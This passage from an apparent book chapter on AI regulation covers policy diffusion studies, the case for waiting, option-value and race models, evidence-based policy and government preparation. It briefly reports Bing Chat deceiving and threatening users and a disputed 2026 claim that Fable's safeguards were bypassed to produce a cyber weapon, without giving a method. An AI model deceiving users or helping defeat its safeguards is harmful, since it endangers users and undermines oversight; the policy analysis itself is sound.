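Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that will later impose one of the tested policies on everyone. This does some harm, because one district has to accept a policy it likes less. But expecting it creates a "policy tournament", in which each district wants its own policy to win and so has more reason to experiment and to test something that also suits the others. Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that this kind of central guidance was not a "power grab" and was needed for the laboratories to work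 properly.

The EU can play this role for its members, but no institution can do so worldwide. International standards bodies offer a weaker prize, and Smuha notes that governments already compete to have their own AI standards adopted there. The result suggests a different order from Erdélyi and Goldsmith's, with national experiments first and common rules afterwards. Governments would still need an early agreement on how to choose the winner, but it would leave the content of the rules open.

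Different laws are also often poor experiments. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, call the idea that states are laboratories a "mythology" that has survived growing recognition of free-riding and risk aversion. They distinguish experiments by rigour, including whether an experiment controls for other influences on the outcome. If a country introduces audits in the same year that a recession cuts hiring, for example, researchers will learn little about the effect of the audits from a simple comparison with its neighbours.

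### Do governments copy what works?

Good policy experiments are of little use unless other governments act on the results. Most of the detailed evidence on whether they do comes from American states, and it is mixed.

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied changes to the Children's Health Insurance Program from 1998 to 2001 by comparing pairs of states year by year. One observation might be whether Ohio's policy moved closer to Oregon's in 1999. With many such pairs, a researcher can see what kind of state the others imitate. Gilardi and Füglister (2008) later explained the method in a practical guide, *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*.

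Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to imitate successful children's health insurance policies than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered costs, and it influenced legislatures more than administrative agencies. That complicates the case for leaving details to agencies, which can change a rule faster but in this programme responded less to evidence that another state's rule worked. States can also learn from each other relatively easily in this area, because officials can count how many children have insurance.

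DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied a much broader sample of 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. They tested whether earlier adoption by similar states predicted that a state would adopt a policy in a given year. They measured similarity by geography, by population and economy, by presidential voting, and by which party controlled the state government.

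Their measure compares the number of similar states that have adopted a policy with the number expected by chance. Suppose 16 states have adopted it. If 5 of them are among the 15 states nearest to the one in question, the measure is 0.01, because that is about what chance would produce. If 10 are, it is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. The coefficients below show how strongly each kind of similarity predicted adoption. The last column converts them into the increase in the odds of adoption when the measure rises from 0 to 1.

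| Earlier adoption by states that are | Earlier coefficient | Coefficient in the 2010s | Increase in odds, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographically close | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 | 52% |
| Similar in population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 | 22% |
| Similar in presidential voting | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 | 62% |
| Fully controlled by the same party | No consistent effect before 2000 | 0.64 | 90% |

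Neighbours mattered about as much in the 2010s as in the 1970s, but political allies came to matter more. Similar opinions among voters don't seem to explain the influence of party control. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' views and data on migration between states, the party coefficient for the 2000s and 2010s fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that since 1990, when one party gains full control of a state's government, the probability of adopting a law that leans its way rises by about 2 percentage points, relative to laws that lean the other way. From 1950 to 1989, gaining full control had no such effect.

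The expansion of Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, is an example. The federal government paid the full cost of newly eligible patients until 2016 and 90 percent afterwards. Republican states were still slower to join or stayed out, although a larger share of their people stood to benefit. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics had not predicted how soon it joined. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) lists cannabis legalisation and voter identification laws as other areas where states may copy their own party.

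These findings don't contradict Volden's. Volden measured whether a policy had succeeded, while DellaVigna and Kim mostly could not, and they present their main results as descriptive. Volden's data also end in 2001, early in the period when party control became important. DellaVigna and Kim could classify 50 of the 53 policies in their sample that economists had evaluated as effective or ineffective, and party politics had become a significant influence on the spread of both kinds. States may still learn from success, but apparently they now learn less readily across party lines.

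Countries don't share political parties, but they do have allies and rivals, and if a similar pattern holds among them, each bloc would learn mostly from its own members. Some international evidence is more encouraging. Callander and Harstad cite a 2011 study by Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri, who attribute most of the worldwide shift towards market policies in the late twentieth century to countries learning from similar countries. They also note that enemies have often copied each other's military methods. Governments can evidently learn from rivals when failing to do so would cause serious and obvious harm, but the harm from a mediocre AI rule is seldom serious or obvious.

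### Fragmentation as a game

Lancieri and colleagues explain why differences between AI rules may persist without teaching governments much. They describe regulation as a game with three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while continuing to serve the same customers. Finally, the government tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. For example, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, the US Congress passed the 2018 CLOUD Act, which lets American investigators with a warrant or subpoena demand data that US companies store anywhere.

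When many governments regulate at once, companies can bargain for lighter rules, and governments can write rules to favour their own industries. The result depends on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose when they can't sell the same product everywhere. If adapting products is cheap, different rules can coexist. If it is expensive but the disagreements are modest, governments may harmonise their rules, or companies may follow the strictest rules everywhere. In AI, adaptation is expensive, and governments are reluctant to compromise because they think national power is at stake. Lancieri and colleagues expect some governments to accept worse AI models in exchange for an advantage over rivals.

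Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect fragmentation, with only brief periods of cooperation. Governments will insist on independence in computing infrastructure and training data, but the cost of separate rules may push allies, particularly those of the United States, to align some of their rules. Lancieri and colleagues also warn that countries could converge on weak rules if companies lobby them all successfully.

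The game has no numerical payoffs, so the prediction depends on a judgement of how much governments care about AI. The prediction is also hard to refute, because almost any mixture of conflict and cooperation would fit it. A binding worldwide agreement or general adoption of the EU's rules would count against it.

The individual steps of the game are more useful because they show how companies' reactions can spoil an experiment. If a strict rule drives developers to a neighbouring country, harm may fall in the first country and rise in the second, and a comparison of the two will exaggerate the rule's benefits. If companies withdraw their products instead, the government learns which products the rule drives away but little about whether it would have made them safer. Small companies have the most reason to withdraw. An article in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler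 Center, argues that divergent rules hurt them most and may leave only large firms able to operate worldwide.

### Evidence that would favour experimentation

The best evidence for experimentation would be a government changing its AI rules because another country's had worked better. Suppose several countries tried different rules for hiring software and measured discrimination in the same way, and a small country's disclosure requirements clearly reduced it more than the EU's audits did. If the EU then replaced its audits with disclosure requirements, neither market power nor party loyalty could easily explain the change. The evidence would be stronger if China and the United States both followed.

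One such case would not be enough, because the changes would have to be fairly common and come soon enough to prevent much of the harm. The argument for coordinating early would be stronger if governments kept inferior rules for years after the results were known, or copied their allies before there were any results. It should be clear much sooner whether countries measure the effects of their AI rules in comparable terms. If they don't, they can't learn much from one another's experiments.

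## The case for waiting until harms are visible

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argues that governments should wait to regulate most uses of AI until something goes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017), a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, calls this approach "permissionless innovation". People may try new technologies and business models unless someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. Governments deal with problems later, "if they develop at all".

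The main alternative to permissionless innovation is the precautionary principle. The Mercatus Center, in a 2016 filing to the White House, described this principle as restricting an innovation until its developers can prove that it will do no harm. Permissionless innovation instead puts the burden of proof on the critics. Usually neither side can prove much about a new technology, so the outcome in most cases depends on who has the burden of proof.

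Thierer and Castillo, who wrote the filing, think that regulators who act on predicted problems rely on their own foresight and will often be wrong. They also point out that AI has no clear boundary. It includes voice recognition, fraud detection and medical diagnosis, and a rule written for one may obstruct another. A ban can also prevent the experiments that would have solved the problem. They would exempt low-risk applications and try less restrictive remedies first, but they accept that some AI may need closer attention if it creates substantial risks to the public. They don't explain what would count as a compelling case before any harm has occurred, and most of the dispute is about that question.

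Advocates of waiting cite American internet policy in the 1990s as their main precedent, calling it the "secret sauce" of the digital revolution. It is good evidence that an industry can flourish under light rules, but weaker evidence that those rules caused the growth. It also doesn't show what harm earlier rules might have prevented.

The 2017 paper also gives an example of how badly people forecast. Eleven of the 25 best-paid American jobs on a 2015 list were in information technology, and none of them appeared in government labour reports from the 1970s and 1980s. But Thierer and colleagues also forecast poorly when they expected most AI to remain "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades. They noted that trading software could not plan a route through traffic or suggest three Chinese restaurants. Ordinary chatbots now attempt all of these tasks. The mistake supports their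 claim that nobody can predict AI well, but it weakens their advice to deal with problems later, because the problems may arrive much sooner than anyone planned for.

Thierer has since moved to the R Street Institute, another think tank, and now wants legislation to secure the delay. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer's comments to a House committee, proposed a pause on new rules. In September 2025, Thierer's testimony at the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* urged Congress to "act promptly" on a national framework. Calling for legislation is more consistent with waiting than it seems, because American states can pass AI laws while Congress does nothing. However, a moratorium is itself an early binding law, with the same risk of lock-in as any other.

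### Rules for the wrong technology

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, offer more specific evidence that early rules miss their target. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act ran to more than 100 pages but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". Early American laws were even narrower. California's 2018 law covered undisclosed bots in sales and elections, and Illinois and New York regulated the use of AI in hiring. Policymakers at the time worried mainly about discrimination and surveillance, but three years later their concern had shifted to chatbots.

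These examples show that early laws were incomplete, which is a milder fault than being harmful. A law against biased hiring software is no less useful because it doesn't cover chatbots. The European text was also only a proposal. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that the Act that took effect in August 2024 provided for a code of practice on general-purpose AI. Lawmakers could make that correction fairly easily because they had not yet passed the law, which gives some support to taking time.

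Nuclear power is a more worrying precedent. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor designs. From 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules increasingly favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although even people at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Bryan and Teodoridis blame regulators for judging the designs on what was then known and ignoring what further experiments might reveal. Regulators probably deserve only part of the blame. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites earlier work by Bryan that traces the industry's path to military priorities, so regulation may have reinforced a choice that the navy and the arms programme had largely made.

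Bryan and Teodoridis fear a similar mistake with AI. A limit on the size of models, for instance, might block larger models that turn out to be easier to control and understand. Researchers dispute whether larger models are easier to control, but imposing the limit early will make it harder for a regulator to find out.

They prefer liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, and would restrict AI in advance only to prevent "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms". Liability lets a company use knowledge that the regulator lacks, but the right level is hard to set. If liability is too strict, companies innovate too little, because they pay for the failures while other people share the benefits of success. If it is too lax, they rush to sell products they know are risky. Even the prospect of liability can have large effects. Gans cites a study in which patenting on medical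 implants fell by 35 percent after it emerged that product liability might be extended. Liability also deters poorly when a disaster would cost more than the company owns, or when nobody can trace the damage to its source.

### Rules that learn

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology regulation at Oxford and Munich, share this doubt about foresight but reject the advice to wait. They wrote *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) after the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, parts of which had not yet come into force. Campaigners saw the revision as a surrender to American pressure. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser accept that politics played a part, but they think changing a rule as knowledge improves is a normal and useful part of regulating.

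They recall that early steam train authorities feared passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. AI regulators may be making the same kind of mistake. But they also say that waiting until the risks are clearer is "a bit like letting pollution run its course" before cleaning up, since a society keeps changing while its government does nothing. They think governments don't have to choose between a bad rule now and no control later, because governments have more than one chance to regulate. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's 2018 paper took the opposite view.

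Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to collect evidence throughout the life of a rule, adjust the rule accordingly, and improve how they learn. The main difficulty, as they concede, is that consensus on a rule is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, so a rule is more likely to persist than to be reviewed, even when new evidence calls for a change. A later chapter discusses the histories of genetic engineering and embryo research, which give some idea of how serious this difficulty is.

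### What waiting is worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in a 1974 paper on whether to develop a natural area. A developer can postpone building but can't restore the wilderness afterwards, so the expected benefits of building now must exceed the expected costs by enough to justify giving up the option to wait.

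As with the Collingridge dilemma, the reasoning applies both to rules, which may be hard to repeal, and to technologies, which may be hard to withdraw. Suppose, for example, that a technology has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. An early rule prevents the harm if the technology is dangerous but wastes 10 if it is harmless. A government that waits loses nothing if the technology is harmless, but if it is dangerous, the government loses 8 from the early damage, plus an entrenchment loss *L* from removing or controlling something that people have come to depend on.

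| Policy | Cost if harmless | Cost if dangerous | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent early rule | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Early rule, repealed if unnecessary | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Wait, with *L* = 5 | 0 | 13 | 3.9 |
| Wait, with *L* = 25 | 0 | 33 | 9.9 |

If the early rule is permanent, waiting costs less than acting early when *L*, the cost of entrenchment, is below about 15.3. If the government would repeal an unnecessary rule after it had cost only 4, waiting costs less only when *L* is below about 1.3.

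Most of the disagreement between Thierer and Mayer-Schönberger can be described as one about how likely governments are to repeal unnecessary rules. With *L* at 5, an early rule is worth having only if the government is at least 74 percent likely to repeal it if it proves unnecessary. Acting early therefore makes sense to someone who trusts governments to review their rules, but not to someone who expects most rules to outlive their purpose.

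Another assumption behind the table is that an early rule guards against the right danger. Suppose that half the time the repealable rule misses the real danger, as the rule-makers in the steam example did, and the country then suffers as much as if it had waited. The expected cost of acting early rises from 2.8 to 4.75 when *L* is 5, and waiting becomes the better choice again. When *L* is 25, it is 7.75, still below the 9.9 for waiting. The risk of targeting the wrong danger is therefore a good reason to delay rules for technologies that are easy to withdraw, but a much weaker one for technologies that are not.

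### How society finds out

In this example, the government learns whether the technology is dangerous without any effort or loss. Formal models of AI regulation differ mainly in how the government learns this, and this difference leads to opposite recommendations.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some sectors can't switch back. People learn about the risk only by waiting. However widely they use the technology, each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none will come.

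Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least damage. In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent and, if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. If disaster struck, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60.

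A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, odd as that seems. One reason is that faster improvement makes a future disaster worse. Another is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a few years' delay at the start loses little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, the result reverses, and a technology that improves faster should spread faster.

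The delays are long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from adopting it early. In the slower-growing case, no sector adopts it until about year 18 under the formula. A technology that was already much better would justify an earlier start. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about conclusions that depend on such assumptions.

Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but a government may not know enough to set one. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed period and let companies in other sectors decide whether to adopt it. Thierer would reject this kind of waiting because a binding rule holds back the technology until people know more. The regulator must also have some idea at the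 outset which sectors are dangerous.

Gans changes the assumption about learning so that a technology's harm may become visible only if people use it. The model has two periods. Wider use in the first makes any harm more likely to show, and the planner then decides how much to use the technology in the second.

Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period if it is safe and a loss of 3 if it is harmful, and the probability of harm is one in four. Without learning, the expected gain is zero. The table shows the expected gain over both periods, ignoring discounting, when the planner learns from use.

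| Use in the first period | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| Full | 0.75 | 0 |

Full use is best if the planner can withdraw the technology, because it reveals any harm in time to stop. But if adoption is permanent, full use reveals harm too late for anyone to act on it, and half use is best. If a laboratory could detect harm half the time without any public use, waiting for its results would be worth 0.375, more than any other option when adoption is permanent.

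Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and building materials but less well where the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a test of a tutoring system may not show whether students lose motivation after a year of use. Where only use can reveal the harm, keeping the technology off the market also delays the evidence. This is probably the best economic argument for permissionless innovation, but it applies only to products that a company can withdraw, and only if somebody notices and reports the harm.

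*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. The paper's solution is a cap on how far the company may expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and raises it as reassuring evidence arrives.

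Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. A company that stays below the cap usually does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and society also benefits from that caution. With a finite number of technology levels, the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure scale, enforce the cap and judge society's gains and losses, none of which is easy in the case of AI. But the model shows that keeping options open can require a rule from the start.

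### Short races and long ones

These models leave out competition between developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to build a dominant AI system in some field. Careless developers skip safety measures, which saves money and lets them work *s* times as fast as careful ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. An inspector may also catch them and cancel their earnings for that round. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

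In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two careless developers win it *s* times as quickly as two careful ones but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*, so both would do better by being careful when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. However, a careless developer who faces a careful rival takes the whole prize instead of half, so careful behaviour spreads only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

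If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are about 33 and 78 percent. Below the first, developers are better off racing, and a safety rule harms them more than it helps. Above the second, they are careful anyway. Regulation helps only in between, where they would all gain from being careful but competition keeps them careless. With more than two developers, this middle range grows and the range where they are careful without regulation disappears, because at least one of them will probably be careless.

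In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize at the end, and careful developers tend to prevail without intervention. They may even be too careful, in which case Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking. A safety rule that improves matters in a short race may therefore be pointless or harmful in a long one.

This model is a poor source of actual thresholds for AI policy. It is not based on data, and it measures welfare by the developers' average payoff, so harm to bystanders counts only if it also lowers the developers' payoffs. Counting harm to the public would presumably justify regulation at lower levels of risk. To use the model, a government would also have to know the risk and the length of the race, which are among the things least known at the start. The published version, *To Regulate or Not*, calls the race "idealised" and warns that belief in a race can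 produce one. Abiri similarly criticises governments that drop safeguards for fear of a rival.

### When the evidence depends on the rules

Waiting makes sense if the missing evidence will arrive. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that much of it won't, because AI companies control what outsiders can study. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. In Gans's terms, public use had revealed the harm, but other developers and regulators learned little from it.

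Published research is also uneven. Researchers can easily count a chatbot's openly offensive statements, but subtler bias is harder to measure and so gets less attention. Long periods of safe operation can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and engineers had discounted warnings partly because of the earlier successes. Companies that regulation would affect also do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

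Industries have exploited demands for proof before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil fuel interests later made similar arguments about the climate. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, wrote afterwards that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

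The history presented by Casper and colleagues is persuasive about motives, but they choose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. A fair test would include false alarms, such as the fear that train passengers would suffocate, where waiting for proof would have been wise. People who ask for evidence are also not always stalling. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and a sincere sceptic could have used the same words.

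Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must disclose, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. A lack of information can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce that information. Their paper lists 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

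Critics reply that paperwork is a burden and that reporting duties lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That is true, but the same duties could weigh more heavily on a small company, and the paper doesn't estimate the cost. It answers the second objection better, arguing that a legislature persuaded by disclosures to go further would be acting on evidence, as critics of early regulation asked. Bryan and Teodoridis could accept most of these measures and still oppose early bans. Thierer would probably resist more of them, but permissionless innovation also requires a way to detect harms when they appear.

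Better reporting won't help if the evidence arrives too late to use. Kolt and colleagues make this argument from complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. Because so many products rely on the same few AI models, one defect can spread through all of them, and a failure in one network can set off failures in others. In such systems, they argue, the case for strong intervention may decline as knowledge improves. For example, closing a border can keep an epidemic out while officials know little about the disease, but it achieves much less once the disease is everywhere, even though officials then know much more about it.

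In the option-value example, this means *L* rises while the government waits. If it rises quickly enough, the harm from delay outweighs the value of the new information. Similarly, if a widely used automated trading tool had a flaw, a regulator who waited for losses to prove it might be too late to prevent a crash.

The comparison with epidemics is limited because epidemiologists can use data from a disease's first weeks to estimate how fast it will spread, but nobody has a comparable estimate for most AI harms. Many of those harms, such as biased hiring decisions, build up steadily and can still be corrected. The argument for acting early is strongest for systems that connect to many others and can fail quickly, and Kolt and colleagues accept that AI in closed settings probably poses less severe risks.

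Kolt and colleagues want early measures to change as conditions do. They compared four AI frameworks from the United States, China and the EU and found that all could be revised in some way, although the EU's AI Act would be difficult to amend. None specified what information would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed triggers may miss unexpected developments. But a government that says it is waiting for evidence can put off acting indefinitely if it never has to say what evidence would be enough.

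## The case for preparing to regulate without regulating yet

A government that postpones AI rules can use the time to hire experts, test systems and decide what it would do in an emergency. People who recommend this share many of Thierer's doubts about early rules, but they don't expect a government to have the knowledge and skill it needs unless it prepares.

Holden Karnofsky wrote *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, while choosing causes for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that within 20 years there would be "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. But he thought that regulating the AI of 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it might slow down systems that posed few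 risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad.

This made it awkward to fund policy research, because people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention to it, which could lead to premature rules. Karnofsky was still interested in funding it, since AI risks had already received so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that premature regulation was "already a live risk". Credible public analysis of whether and when to regulate would then improve decisions, even if it only made the case against regulation for the foreseeable future.

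The argument works only if the analysts are free to conclude that rules are a bad idea. A funder worried about catastrophe may attract researchers who share the worry, and Karnofsky listed an "echo chamber" among the risks of the programme. One safeguard is to fund people who disagree. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers from groups the organisation has funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop pathogens, and the other found that current models didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. They also show how the organisation's view of regulation has changed. In 2020 a colleague was unsure whether tighter rules would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by favouring countries with lower standards. The organisation now counts California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers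 publish their safety policies, among the proposals it finds valuable.

In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) argued that it made no sense to call AI policy premature, because governments already had AI policies and could only choose whether to make them informed or uninformed. They were responding to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said it was much too early to think about regulation. AI already affected billions of people, they wrote, and a patchwork of policies already affected AI. Some policies, such as state laws on driverless cars, dealt with AI directly. Patent law, liability and the minimum wage influenced it indirectly. A higher minimum wage, for example, makes automation more profitable. School curricula and city plans had little effect on AI, but officials would make them badly if they ignored it.

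This is a good reply to anyone who wants to postpone thinking about the subject, but a weaker one to someone who opposes new restrictions, since a country can have patent laws and still be right not to license chatbots. But most of Brundage and Bryson's proposals were not restrictive. They wanted a federal commission to build up expertise, quicker hiring at competitive pay, and a continuing study across government of several possible futures. To illustrate the shortage of expertise, they noted that the US Department of Transportation had needed NASA's help to investigate reports of Toyota cars accelerating on their own. They also warned that the research could be wasted. The Human Genome Project had paid for studies of its ethical and legal implications, which were widely thought to have influenced neither policy nor the science. They therefore wanted such work built into technical projects.

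### Radical optionality

The most detailed recent version of this position is *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. It advises governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while rapidly building the capacity to regulate well later.

Winter and Bullock assume that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will cause, or how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree, because it will have military as well as civilian uses, and that the institutions for doing so take years to build. A preview of their essay listed another assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The case for preparation doesn't need it, because someone who expects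 a disaster also has reason to want a competent government. But Winter and Bullock rely on a similar belief when they reject stricter rules, arguing that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

The case for preparing now depends most on the assumption about lead times. If a government could recruit specialists and write sound rules within a month of discovering a danger, it would have little reason to start now.

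The strategy is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They think almost any amount of public money is justified, even on a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted, and that the main concern should be lost innovation. This argument supports a large budget, but it doesn't help an official choose between measures, since nearly any measure with a small chance of helping would qualify.

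The first proposed measures would require companies to disclose information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make them give it to a government agency. Outside researchers can examine what companies publish, but companies can tell an agency more without exposing trade secrets. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once companies are reporting, Winter and Bullock would add audits to check whether the companies' safety plans are adequate and whether the companies follow them.

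Employees may know about dangers that their company doesn't report. SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they are responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock want federal protection for anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. They give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing it without warning might have done great damage and would probably have been legal.

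Agencies would also need secure ways to share this information with each other and with allied governments. American and British testers already exchange some results. Winter and Bullock propose assuring companies that certain exchanges of safety information don't violate competition law.

They want agencies, not legislatures, to define which AI systems a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the threshold would clearly have become outdated. However, the threshold was probably meant to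 reassure start-ups that the law would never cover them, and a definition that an agency can change offers less reassurance.

Governments should also learn to test models themselves and support independent testers. In the United States, Winter and Bullock would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, in statute and increase its funding. They would also have the government recruit more specialists than current work requires, including a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies.

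Finally, a government can't control how people use a model that a foreign power has stolen. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary standards for protecting model weights. The government could encourage companies to adopt them by making them a requirement in its contracts. Winter and Bullock also oppose the kind of moratorium on state AI laws that Thierer has supported. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a moratorium would be hard to reverse, and Congress might not pass anything to replace it.

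### What preparation is worth

The previous chapter's option-value example, with its 0.3 probability of danger, shows roughly when preparation is worthwhile. Suppose that spending 1 on preparation cuts the entrenchment loss *L* from 25 to 5, because the government already has the staff and information it needs to act.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait without preparing | 9.9 |
| Permanent early rule | 7.0 |
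| Prepare, then wait | 4.9 |
| Early rule, repealed if unnecessary | 2.8 |

The assumed cut in *L* from 25 to 5 is generous, but a much smaller cut would still justify preparing. Spending 1 on preparation is worthwhile if it reduces *L* by more than about 3.3, and preparation also beats the permanent rule if it brings *L* below 12.

An early rule works even better than preparing without regulating if the government really would repeal it when it proved unnecessary, which weakens the case for waiting. But this advantage disappears if the chance of repeal is below 50 percent. It also disappears if the rule misses the real danger more than about one time in five and the country then suffers as much as if it had waited unprepared. Winter and Bullock expect both problems because they think governments predict technology badly and rarely change course. A government could also regulate early while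 preparing, since the experts it hires to prepare later rules could review the early ones.

### Rules made in a panic

An unprepared government may also rush to regulate and do it badly. In October 2024 Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampered progress without preventing harm. To show how fast AI was improving, the company cited a test of real programming problems on which the best score had risen from about 2 to 49 percent in a year.

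Anthropic wanted binding rules sooner than Winter and Bullock do, but wanted them to be narrow. Companies would publish safety policies and risk evaluations, someone would verify them, and the law would give companies an incentive to make the policies effective. The proposal was modeled on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards once a system reaches a defined level of capability. The company called such policies a "prototype" for regulation. It stood to benefit, because complying with a law based on its existing practice would cost it less than it would cost rivals that worked differently. That is a good reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't make the warning about panic wrong.

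The eighteen months ended in April 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

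Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames Fable's 18 days offline on the lack of any trusted process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate response. With such a process, the government might have required a patch and monitoring for a minor flaw, or restricted some users' access for a more serious one.

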